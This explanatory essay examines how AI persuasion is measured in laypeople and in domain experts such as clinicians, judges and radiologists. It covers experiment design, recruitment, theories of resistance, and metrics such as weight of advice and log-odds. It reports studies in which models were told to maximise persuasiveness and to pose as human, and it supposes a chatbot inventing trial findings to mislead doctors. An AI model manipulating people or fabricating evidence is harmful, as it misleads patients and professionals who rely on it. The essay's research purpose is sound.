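# Measuring how well AI persuades domain experts rather than laypeople

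## What persuasion tests measure and who takes them

Researchers test how well an AI system persuades by having people talk with it and measuring how far their opinions move. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest such studies, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 large language models instructed to persuade people on political issues. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and by 10.6 points when told to rely on facts and evidence.

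The participants were members of the public who answer surveys for pay. Some of the worry about persuasive AI, however, is about professionals whose judgement other people depend on. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that persuasive or overconfident AI output could anchor clinicians on wrong decisions and so endanger patients. If a chatbot moves online survey participants by ten points, we need to know what those points measure and whose opinions went into them before we can tell what the result implies for a cardiologist judging a claim about heart disease.

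### The standard test

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments that followed much the same plan and illustrates the usual procedure. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy statement on three items, each scored from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation. The persuasive conversations ran for two to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. After the conversation, participants rated the same statement again. The party trying to change a mind is the persuader, and the person whose mind may change is the persuadee.

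The persuasive effect is the average change in the treated group minus the average change in the control group:

persuasive effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the treated group's average rises from 45 to 58 and the control group's rises from 45 to 48. The persuasive effect is 10 points, the treated group's 13-point rise minus the control group's 3-point rise.

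The control group's 3-point change has nothing to do with the persuader's arguments. People seldom give the same number twice. Those who started near an end of the scale tend to drift back towards the middle, some people think the matter over between the two ratings, and some guess that the researchers hope to see movement and change their answers to match. The control group goes through the same steps without the arguments, so subtracting its change removes whatever the procedure itself produced. In the 2026 experiments, the control participants chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic, so the subtraction also removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot.

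In practice, both teams compare the two groups' ratings after the conversation and adjust for the earlier ratings. This estimates the same quantity because random assignment makes the groups' average starting ratings equal apart from chance. The adjustment removes much of the noise that comes from people starting with different ratings.

The size of a measured effect depends on the control. A ten-point effect against a chat about no particular topic is the difference between persuasion and no persuasion. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation used a harder comparison, in which control participants read information cards that favoured one side. An AI system could score lower on that test while being just as persuasive, because the cards persuade too. Effects from different studies therefore should not be compared directly unless their controls match.

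The number usually measures opinion within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested participants a month later in their 2025 work, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The number is also an average over people who may respond very differently. Among participants who initially disagreed with the statement, the 2025 effect averaged 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 points overall, no doubt partly because they had more room to move.

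A moderator is a trait of the person or setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. Initial disagreement is one example, and professional expertise may be another. Random assignment does not settle whether expertise is a moderator. It makes the treated and control groups alike, which supports the conclusion that the conversation changed the participants' views, but it does not make the participants resemble cardiologists. Applying the ten-point effect to cardiologists requires either assuming that expertise is not a moderator or knowing how strong a moderator it is. A sample with hardly any cardiologists cannot show how strong it is, however large the sample.

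The claims put to laypeople also differ from those put to experts. Hackenburg and colleagues picked their first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, so opinions could move in either direction. Opinions on immigration or taxation also mix facts with values. So does the decision whether a particular patient should take a blood thinner, but a cardiologist brings training, remembered cases and some knowledge of the trials to it, and may well start near one end of the scale, at 5 or 95.

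### Persuasion, manipulation and advice

Persuasion is communication meant to change what a person believes, prefers or does. Hölbling and colleagues define it similarly and stress that the attempt is deliberate. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence and leaves the target free to weigh them. The distinction comes from the framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The standard test cannot distinguish the two, so a ten-point shift caused by a sound argument gets the same score as one caused by an invented statistic.

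AI advice is a recommendation meant to help someone make a decision, and the model has no instruction to win the person over. In the persuasion experiment behind *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), by contrast, researchers gave the model a survey respondent's answer to an economics question and told it to bring the respondent round to the economists' view. The instructions included the line "Strategically select your arguments, tone, and style to maximize persuasiveness." The researchers also told the model to try to pass for a human.

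By comparison, clinicians in a skin-cancer study by Chanda and colleagues, whose data *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses, diagnosed 15 images of skin lesions as either melanomas or harmless moles. They then reviewed the same lesions with the AI system's diagnosis and accuracy figures, and a third time with an explanation of what the system had detected. Nobody had instructed the system to change clinicians' minds. It gave its most likely diagnosis, which they could accept or reject.

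Most evidence on clinicians comes from studies of this second kind. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, showed 420 American physicians written cases in which a fictional tool recommended treating or not treating, and asked how confident they felt. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of a language model's explanation affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Most evidence on the public comes from studies of deliberate persuasion. The two literatures therefore differ in both audience and task, so if doctors' views shifted less (or more) than survey participants' did, we cannot tell which difference was responsible.

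Persuasion and advice studies set different tasks, and the differences could easily matter. A persuader argues for a side the researchers chose beforehand, whether or not it is true. An advisory system usually gives its own best estimate and is right most of the time, so following it is often sensible. The two kinds of study also produce scores that can't be converted into each other, because persuasion studies measure opinion change in points, while advice studies mostly count correct diagnoses.

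Even a single team can find it hard to give laypeople and experts the same task. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave AI advice to 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the work, describes the influence of the AI's fluent explanations as falling sharply, though not completely, with clinical training. But the laypeople had to choose between melanoma and mole, while the physicians had to name a disease from an open-ended range of possibilities. Xu and colleagues write that the two studies are not directly comparable, and for that reason they recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task.

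Advice and persuasion sometimes overlap. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an advisor always disagreed with the participant on the last question, and so argued for a true claim half of the time and a false one the other half. The exchange was framed as advice, but its purpose was to persuade. Designs like this may be the most useful way to connect research on advice with research on persuasion, because they fix the advisor's side in advance and still have a right answer to score against.

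### Which experts?

Several prominent results from 2026 use the word "expert" but don't measure how well AI persuades experts. When Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuades expert humans, the experts are champion debaters and professional canvassers who compete with the AI as persuaders, and the people being persuaded are members of the public earning about £12 an hour. In the economics experiment, the instructions call the model itself "a political persuasion expert", and it argues for the consensus view of academic economists to ordinary survey respondents.

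A domain expert has training and practice in the field to which a disputed claim belongs, while a layperson has no training in that field. The same person can be either, depending on the claim. A cardiologist is a domain expert on heart failure, a layperson on tax law, and somewhere in between on rashes. On tax law, a medical degree gives the cardiologist general education and perhaps confidence, but no knowledge of the rules.

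General education is no substitute for expertise in the subject being tested. A history graduate, for example, is a layperson on anticoagulants. Hölbling and colleagues sorted the participants in their seven studies into "general population" and "educated", and had no category for people judging claims in their own profession.

Researchers can identify domain experts by credentials, years of practice or tested skill, and these measures do not always agree. The physicians in the dermatology study had practised for 1 to 25 years, six on average. Without AI help, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 per cent of cases, and one of their three permitted guesses was correct in 16.1 per cent. The task was hard because they had a photograph and no patient to examine, and the researchers had deliberately included conditions that doctors diagnose less well on dark skin. Still, a medical licence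 is evidently a poor guide to how well a doctor can check an AI system's claim about a particular photograph. A study that sorts people by licence alone may be comparing laypeople with professionals who know only somewhat more about the question at hand.

### Where the participants come from

Nearly all participants in persuasion tests come from online panels, run by companies that keep a pool of people willing to do studies for money. All seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues recruited from panels such as Prolific, Lucid and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) lists a wider set of persuasion experiments, which mostly used the same panels, plus CloudResearch and one university's study pool. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) randomised 8,412 people in one study and 10,317 in another, all of them UK residents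 on Prolific.

Online recruitment platforms can supply many participants quickly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used Prolific rather than undergraduates because it needed many people online at the same moment to pair them for live conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues collected their 76,977 participants in a little over five months, between December 2024 and May 2025. Some of those people were probably nurses or accountants, and a few may by chance have drawn a question about their own line of work. But the sample was spread over 707 issues, so there is little to learn from these chance matches.

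Professionals are far harder to recruit than laypeople. Kim and colleagues expected about one physician in twenty to respond, so they drew a sample of 10,000 to reach 420, and needed about eight months. *Triadic relations in healthcare* reports a survey emailed to 2,444 physicians at a single hospital, with no payment offered. Of the 366 surveys returned, 47 were blank.

Money helps recruit experts less than one would expect. Marcus, Olfson and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Experiment of Mailed Incentives to Improve Emergency Physician Survey Participation*, offered 280 American emergency physicians $200 for an 11-minute questionnaire, or more than $1,000 an hour. After an emailed invitation and five reminders, 20 had completed it. The researchers then posted letters to 200 of those who had not answered. Of those sent only a letter, 8.8 per cent responded, compared with 35.6 per cent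 of those whose letter contained a two-dollar bill. Response rates like these raise doubts about whether respondents are typical, since doctors who answer a stranger's survey about AI may be unusually interested in AI or have more free time than their colleagues.

Panels now also sell access to professionals. In *Introducing Domain Experts*, Prolific recommends paying healthcare professionals at least $100 an hour. The US participants in the experiment with the contrary advisor earned $16.50 an hour. At these rates, a thousand half-hour sessions would cost $50,000 with healthcare professionals and $8,250 with the US participants, before fees.

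Researchers also have to check that the professionals they recruit have the expertise they claim. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an ordinary approach, in which the researchers used Prolific's built-in filters for job role and frequency of AI use to find likely AI developers or compliance experts. That may be enough for a survey of opinions about a form, but it is weak support for a claim about how expertise protects people against persuasion. Prolific's newer service is stricter. According to Prolific's *Domain Experts*, its general healthcare group consists of licensed professionals, and candidates for its expert groups are tested on the skill they claim.

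Prolific says in *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare* that researchers can now reach more than 20,000 doctors, nurses and other health workers with checked credentials, in over 35 specialties. If they were spread evenly, each specialty would have fewer than 600 people. The 2026 persuasion experiments aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, so at that number there would be too few cardiologists to fill even one arm of a test of the same size.

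## Why expertise might protect against persuasion or increase it

Psychologists disagree about whether expertise makes people harder to persuade. A cardiologist knows more about heart disease than a layperson and should find it easier to reject a bad argument about it. But the same knowledge makes technical arguments easier to follow, and long practice can make people overconfident. Most of the research behind these expectations predates chatbots.

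### Knowledge as a defence

The best-known theory of how people respond to persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message and comparing it with what one already knows. How much people do this varies with the situation, as Petty (2020) stresses in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model*, and depends on whether they care about the question and know enough to think about it. People who think hard respond mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who don't tend to go by surface cues, such as the speaker's credentials.

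On this theory, whether a message persuades depends largely on the thoughts it prompts in the reader. A cardiologist who reads that a drug halves the risk of stroke may remember that the trial left out patients over 75, or that an earlier drug looked just as good and then failed. These thoughts are counterarguments, and the more of them a message prompts, the less it persuades. A layperson who reads the same sentence can think of few counterarguments.

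*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) compared people by how much relevant information they could recall. Among people who could recall little, long messages were more persuasive than short ones. People who could recall a moderate amount behaved much like those who could recall a lot. If that holds generally, a reasonably well-informed layperson may be about as hard to fool as a specialist, although moderate knowledge probably protects people less on a question about drug doses than on an everyday one.

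A chatbot can easily produce long messages. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models changed people's opinions more when told to rely on facts and evidence. The number of facts alone may impress a reader who can't judge them.

A strong argument should persuade someone who thinks about it carefully more than someone who barely listens. The theory therefore implies that experts are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so weak arguments should persuade them less than they persuade laypeople, and strong arguments perhaps more.

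It is also unclear how well the theory fits conversations with AI. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four AI persuasion strategies, some of which had people interact with the AI to get them to engage more deeply with the argument. All four changed attitudes, but interaction added little to the effect of a single generic message. Perhaps the participants knew too little about the issues for extra thought to make much difference, and experts might respond differently.

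Experts can also check claims. A cardiologist knows which guideline to open and can tell whether a trial supports the sentence that cites it. Checking protects experts even when they don't remember the relevant facts, but it takes time and access to sources, and a short conversation on a survey platform offers little of either.

### Knowledge as a weakness

Experts may overrate their own judgement. For example, the unaided physicians in the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues would usually have been wrong to strongly trust a first impression. Such overconfidence makes people resist both good and bad advice.

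People who feel like experts may also feel less obliged to listen. *Closed-minded Experts* (Roberto, 2017) quotes an example from the psychologist Victor Ottati and his colleagues. At a seminar on cancer, social norms oblige laypeople to listen with an open mind because they know little, while a cancer researcher has earned the right to be more dogmatic. *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (Ottati, Price and colleagues, 2015) calls this the earned dogmatism hypothesis and supports it with six experiments, in which situations that made people feel highly expert also made their thinking more closed-minded.

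The experiments changed how expert people felt without changing what they knew. Years of training might instead make people more open-minded, since anyone who becomes an expert has been wrong many times. Calin-Jageman (2018), in *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)*, found the earned dogmatism effect with some ways of making people feel expert but not with others. Earned dogmatism is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about cardiologists, but it gives only weak grounds for predicting how they will respond to persuasion.

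Real expertise can make people rigid too. *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* discusses the management scholar Erik Dane's idea that experts' mental frameworks for their own field become very stable, partly because they use them so often. *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* describes three experiments with experienced tax practitioners and students new to tax. When the researchers introduced new rules, the practitioners performed worse because their old knowledge interfered, while the students learned the rules quickly and improved. Similarly, a doctor trained before a guideline changed might resist an AI system that correctly states the new one.

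Skill in argument brings a different risk because it can strengthen motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge information by whether it serves some goal other than accuracy, such as staying in good standing with one's group. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) cites several studies in which the people most able and inclined to reason analytically were the most politically divided on questions such as climate change. Skilled reasoners seem better at finding fault with evidence they dislike. A surgeon who has built a career on one operation has a motive to dismiss a trial that counts against it and the training to find the trial's flaws.

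In all these cases, experts change their views too little. They may also change them too much, because they can understand evidence that laypeople may not. Suppose a chatbot claims that a drug's benefit disappears in patients with poor kidney function. A layperson may ignore this, while a cardiologist sees that it affects many of her patients. If the chatbot invented the finding, it is more likely to mislead the cardiologist than the layperson.

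### How far should an expert move?

Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for combining an existing belief with new evidence, shows how these arguments fit together. In its simplest form, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief (the prior) and the value the message argues for:

posterior mean = (prior weight × prior + message weight × message) / (prior weight + message weight)

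The weights express how much information supports each number. For example, an expert might be estimating what percentage of patients respond to a certain drug. An expert with a prior of 40 and a prior weight of 20 is as sure as someone who started with no opinion and then saw 8 of 20 patients respond. A message that argues for 80 with a weight of 5 counts as much as seeing 4 of 5 more patients respond. The expert now has the equivalent of 12 responders out of 25, or 48 per cent.

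A layperson might also start at 40, but with a prior weight of only 2. The same message moves the layperson to (2 × 40 + 5 × 80) / 7, which is 68.6. The layperson has moved 28.6 points and the expert 8, although both trusted the message equally and updated by the same rule.

If the expert checks the message, finds that it rests on a sound trial, and gives it a weight of 20, the expert's new belief is (20 × 40 + 20 × 80) / 40, or 60. Being able to check the message has made the expert move 20 points instead of 8. The table also shows how far each person ends up from the truth, first if the message is right and then if the prior was right.

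| Person | Prior weight | Message weight | New belief | Error if the truth is 80 | Error if the truth is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2 | 5 | 68.6 | 11.4 | 28.6 |
| Expert who cannot check the message | 20 | 5 | 48 | 32 | 8 |
| Expert who checks the message and accepts it | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

An expert who barely changes their belief makes the largest error in the table when the message is true, but looks wise when it is false. The bottom right cell describes an expert who checked the message and reached the wrong conclusion, perhaps because the chatbot cited a convincing trial that doesn't exist. That expert ends up further from the truth than one who couldn't check.

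An expert can even move further than a layperson. If the message is so technical that the layperson gives it a weight of only 0.5, the layperson moves from 40 to 48, while the expert who accepts it still moves to 60.

Researchers who study advice use the term "weight of advice" for the share of the distance that a person moves. Here it is 71 per cent for the layperson, 20 per cent for the expert who can't check the message and 50 per cent for the expert who accepts it after checking. A low weight of advice doesn't prove good judgement. Suppose an overconfident expert treats their experience as worth 20 patients when it is really worth five. Given a message also worth five patients, this expert moves to 48 but should have moved to 60. A closed-minded expert who could have checked the message but didn't also stops at 48. On a persuasion test, both get the same score as a colleague who had good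 reason to be cautious. How far an expert should move depends on whether the claim is true and whether the expert can find that out.

Kahan and colleagues raise a similar problem with an earlier study, in which judges and law students read research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Readers who keep their opinions after seeing contrary research may be biased, or they may have read equally good studies on the other side, which would make keeping their opinions reasonable. The Bayesian rule still gives a test of bias, because the weight of evidence should depend on how researchers produced it, never on whether its conclusion is welcome. Researchers can apply the test by changing only the conclusion of the evidence, or only an irrelevant detail of a case, and checking whether people's judgement changes.

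### Judges, lawyers and the public

Kahan and colleagues used the second method in their own experiment, which compared experts with laypeople on a task in the experts' field. They recruited 253 American state judges, most of them at judicial conferences, along with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. All the participants imagined they were judges and ruled on two cases in which the wording of a law was ambiguous.

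One case concerned a law against leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who were building a fence to stop illegal crossings and meant to drink the water themselves. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre. Depending on the version, the centre either gave out information on abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion. The question was whether the officer had to know that the leak was illegal to be guilty of a crime. None of the altered details affected what the law meant.

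The public's rulings followed their values. Among those who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77 per cent ruled against the aid workers and 41 per cent against the construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52 and 74 per cent. From both cases, Kahan and colleagues estimated how much likelier people were to find a violation when that ruling suited their values:

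| Group | Shift towards the congenial ruling, in percentage points | Margin of error (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The 27-point gap between the public and the judges is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence on smaller biases is less decisive. The judges' results were 20 times as likely if the judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias. For the lawyers, the ratio was only about two to one, so a modest bias is still quite possible.

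The participants also rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming and the legalisation of marijuana. On these questions the judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as everyone else, so whatever protected them when they read statutes did not make them more impartial in general. It can hardly have been general reasoning ability, which they could also have applied to the climate questions. Kahan and colleagues attribute it to experience with many disputes, which lets lawyers and judges recognise what kind of case is in front of them and attend to the features that matter in law.

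Cardiologists may well have similar professional judgement about patients. But the experiment involved no persuader. It tested whether professionals ignore an irrelevant detail, whereas a skilful persuader supplies details that look relevant, which experts would be trained to notice. The agreement among judges also doesn't prove that they were right, since the researchers deliberately chose laws that could be read either way. I expect professional judgement to protect a doctor better against flattery or a political slant than against a false but plausible trial result.

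### Arguing with a machine

Counterarguments protect only the people who make them, and people seem less inclined to argue with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed everyday opinions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to persuade each person of the opposite view. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's position as fixed or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all, so participants may have seen little point in arguing.

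Experts could lose a lot by not objecting. A cardiologist who doesn't bother to object gives up a main advantage of training, which a layperson with no counterarguments never had. But a doctor may care more about an error in cardiology than about the best time to exercise, and may reject a claim without typing anything. The elaboration likelihood model is about the counterarguments people think of, which a transcript may not show.

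Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI wrote them. This may be because people consider AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading (Stanford, 2025). A cardiologist is less likely than a layperson to think a chatbot is better informed about the heart, so on this explanation the AI label should matter less to experts in their own field. If the cause is instead reluctance to argue, the label should matter to experts at least as much as to laypeople.

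The AI label may not always affect persuasion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that these conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. FBK, an Italian research institute, describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more often, but the researchers could not tell whether the belief caused the agreement or the other way round. Tomaino's experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decided what each participant believed.

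Arguing with a chatbot may not help experts much. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group staff who used a language model on a business case. When the consultants questioned its suggestions, the model repeated its position and defended it more strongly the more they pushed. An expert who objects to a chatbot's claim may therefore get a longer and more fluent case for it. MIT Sloan advises checking the output outside the chat.

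### Predictions that data could separate

Researchers can tell these explanations apart if they measure belief change separately for true and false claims, not just on average. If experts resist only because their prior beliefs are firm, they should move less than laypeople whether a claim is true or false. If they resist because they can check claims, they should move a long way for true claims and hardly at all for false ones, and taking away their time or sources should shrink that gap.

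Overconfidence and earned dogmatism would lead experts to change their views only slightly, even when a claim is true and they can confirm it. Motivated reasoning would lead them to accept evidence for conclusions that suit them and find fault with equally good evidence against those conclusions.

Testing cardiologists on claims about tax law would also help explain why experts resist persuasion. If knowledge or trained judgment protects them, the protection should disappear outside their field, as it did for the judges on climate change. If they are as hard to persuade about tax law as about cardiology, the cause is more likely a general trait, such as confidence or stubbornness.

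Technical evidence could make experts easier to persuade than laypeople, reversing the usual ranking. Laypeople should still be more persuaded by a message that is fluent but has little substance. But if a message is full of technical detail that only experts can follow, it should persuade them more. If that detail is false and they can't check it, experts could also be easier to mislead.

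## How to measure a change of belief in a clinician

To test these predictions, researchers need to know what a clinician believed before and after hearing from the AI. Agreement ratings from 0 to 100 work well enough for laypeople judging a tax policy, but clinicians seldom hold professional beliefs in that form. A doctor thinks, for example, that a patient probably has pneumonia, or that a scan can wait.

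Clinicians can seem easy to persuade or almost impossible to persuade, depending on whether a study measures their estimates or their decisions. In one experiment, British general practitioners (GPs) moved their estimates of a patient's cancer risk more than half of the way to an algorithm's figure, but completely switched their decisions about referring the patient only 3 per cent of the time.

### Asking for a probability

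Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 GPs 20 clinical vignettes, which are written or filmed patient cases for clinicians to judge. The GPs estimated how many out of 100 patients like the one described would have bowel cancer. They then saw the estimate of an algorithm based on a study of 2.5 million UK patients, and answered again.

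GPs don't normally put numbers on such judgements, so the researchers first gave them three practice cases with risks of 1, 6 and 40 per cent. Even after practice, two doctors with the same hunch may give different numbers, one saying 20 per cent and the other 40. It is therefore safer to measure how much each doctor's estimate changes than to compare raw estimates between doctors.

The formula for weight of advice is:

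weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A GP who raises an estimate from 20 per cent to 50 per cent after advice of 80 per cent has moved 30 of the 60 points between the first estimate and the advice, and scores 0.5. A GP who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

The GPs' average score was 0.54, but they moved about half-way to the algorithm's figure in only 12 per cent of responses. They ignored the algorithm in 29 per cent and adopted its figure outright in 27 per cent. The distribution of scores matters at least as much as the average, because an AI that fully persuades doctors half of the time poses a different risk from one that always moves them half-way.

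Weight of advice has other weaknesses. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so Pálfi and colleagues had to drop 7 per cent of responses. They also followed the usual practice of replacing negative scores with 0 and scores above 1 with 1. This affected only 3 per cent of their data, but in a persuasion test it would hide the people who moved away from the persuader. Small changes also produce large differences in score when the first estimate is close to the advice. For example, a doctor who moves from 78 to 79 after hearing 80 scores 0.5.

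A bigger problem for persuasion research is that the formula only works when the advice is a number. A chatbot arguing that cardiologists overuse a drug may never give a number. Researchers can assign a number to the chatbot's position beforehand, but the score then depends partly on their choice.

Weight of advice is good for comparing sources when the advice is a number. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care clinicians for the probability that a patient with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. All the clinicians then received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician. The average weight of advice was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician. The clinicians were also told that the algorithm was as accurate as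 a doctor or nurse, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests that professionals pay some attention to an AI label even when judging the kind of patient they treat.

### Why points mislead near the ends of the scale

A move from 2 per cent to 10 per cent is only 8 points, but it takes a lot of evidence to justify. The log-odds shift measures movement in a way that reflects this:

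logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

log-odds shift = logit(final) − logit(initial)

The odds for a probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayesian updating, evidence multiplies the odds and so adds to their logarithm. Equal shifts in log odds therefore correspond to equally strong evidence, whatever probability the person started with.

| Initial estimate | Final estimate | Change in points | Odds multiplied by | Log-odds shift |
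|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30 | 4.0 | 1.39 |
| 2% | 10% | 8 | 5.4 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 98% | 8 | 5.4 | 1.69 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.70 |

Changes in percentage points can mislead when comparing experts with laypeople, because experts are more likely to start near an end of the scale. Suppose a layperson starts at 50 per cent and a cardiologist at 5 per cent, and both accept evidence that multiplies the odds by four. The layperson moves to 80 per cent, a change of 30 points, and the cardiologist to about 17 per cent, a change of 12. A careless reader would conclude that expertise protects against persuasion, although both responded identically to the evidence.

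Log-odds have the opposite problem, because they exaggerate small changes near 0 and 100 per cent. If a doctor answers 1 per cent on one occasion and 2 per cent on another, for no particular reason, the log-odds shift by 0.70, about the same as for a move from 50 to 67 per cent. Answers of 0 and 100 have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace them with less extreme values. If they treat every answer below 5 per cent as 5, the shift from 2 to 10 per cent shrinks from 1.69 to 0.75. Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the scale or the cut-off if the analysis reports both points and log-odds and states the cut-off.

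### When a change of belief changes a decision

Whether the estimate crosses the level at which the doctor acts may matter more to the patient than how far it moves. In England, the guideline body NICE sets the threshold for urgent cancer referral at a risk of 3 per cent. If a GP who applies it raises their estimate from 2 to 4 per cent, the patient is now referred urgently, with a target of seeing a specialist within two weeks. A GP whose estimate rises from 20 to 50 per cent would have referred the patient anyway.

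This probably explains much of the contrast in the GP experiment. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) analysed the referral decisions of the same GPs, who rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to refer each patient. The rating changed in 26 per cent of cases, far more often than the decision reversed. The changes were mostly useful, since the odds that a decision agreed with the NICE threshold rose by 45 per cent.

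Decisions also depend on what the doctor fears. Two GPs can agree that a patient's risk of cancer is 3 per cent and still disagree about referral, because one worries more about missing a cancer and the other about needless tests. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 200 GPs, builds on earlier evidence that willingness to refer is a fairly stable trait of the individual doctor. A persuader could influence that willingness, for instance by dwelling on a lawsuit over a missed tumour, and so change the decision without changing the doctor's estimate of the risk. Researchers can distinguish this effect from a change of belief by recording both the estimate and the decision.

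### Diagnoses, and why accuracy is a poor measure of persuasion

Many studies ask for a diagnosis instead of a probability. A single top choice is easy to give and score, but it changes only when a different diagnosis moves into first place. A doctor whose confidence in pneumonia falls from 90 to 55 per cent after talking to a chatbot still answers "pneumonia". A ranked list also shows changes below first place, such as pulmonary embolism rising from fourth to second. But ranks don't show how much more likely the doctor thinks one diagnosis is than the next, and a doctor can add the AI's suggestion to the bottom of the list as a precaution, without taking it seriously.

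Researchers then usually count how many answers are correct. This is the right measure of whether the AI helps patients, but it can miss nearly all of the AI's influence on doctors, because switches to right answers cancel switches to wrong ones. In the invented example below, 200 clinicians each diagnose one case and then see the AI's diagnosis, which is right for half of them.

| What the clinician did | AI was right | AI was wrong | Total |
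|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Changed from right to the AI's wrong answer | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Changed from right to some other wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Changed from another wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Did not change | 78 | 70 | 148 |
| All clinicians | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Fifty-two of the 200 clinicians changed their diagnosis, 46 of them to the one the AI had given. Accuracy stayed the same because 22 clinicians changed from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong.

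The best measure of persuasion is how many clinicians adopt the AI's particular wrong answer. Here 26 of the 100 clinicians who received wrong advice did so. Eight of those 26 had already been wrong, so a count of right-to-wrong changes would leave them out. A wrong answer that nobody would think of unprompted is especially strong evidence, because a clinician who gives it almost certainly got it from the AI.

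Some clinicians change their minds simply because they look again. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the AI had agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis, so wrong advice from the AI could explain at most 13. A control group that looks at each image twice without AI would show how often clinicians change a diagnosis just from looking again.

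### The radiologists who moved without improving

A large experiment with radiologists came close to the flat accuracy in the invented table. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the averaged judgement of five specialists as the correct answer.

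The AI matched the specialists' judgments more closely than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. When radiologists could see its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3 per cent. Their accuracy did not improve on average, because the predictions improved it when the AI was confident that a finding was absent but reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

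To work out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief change in log-odds:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds before)

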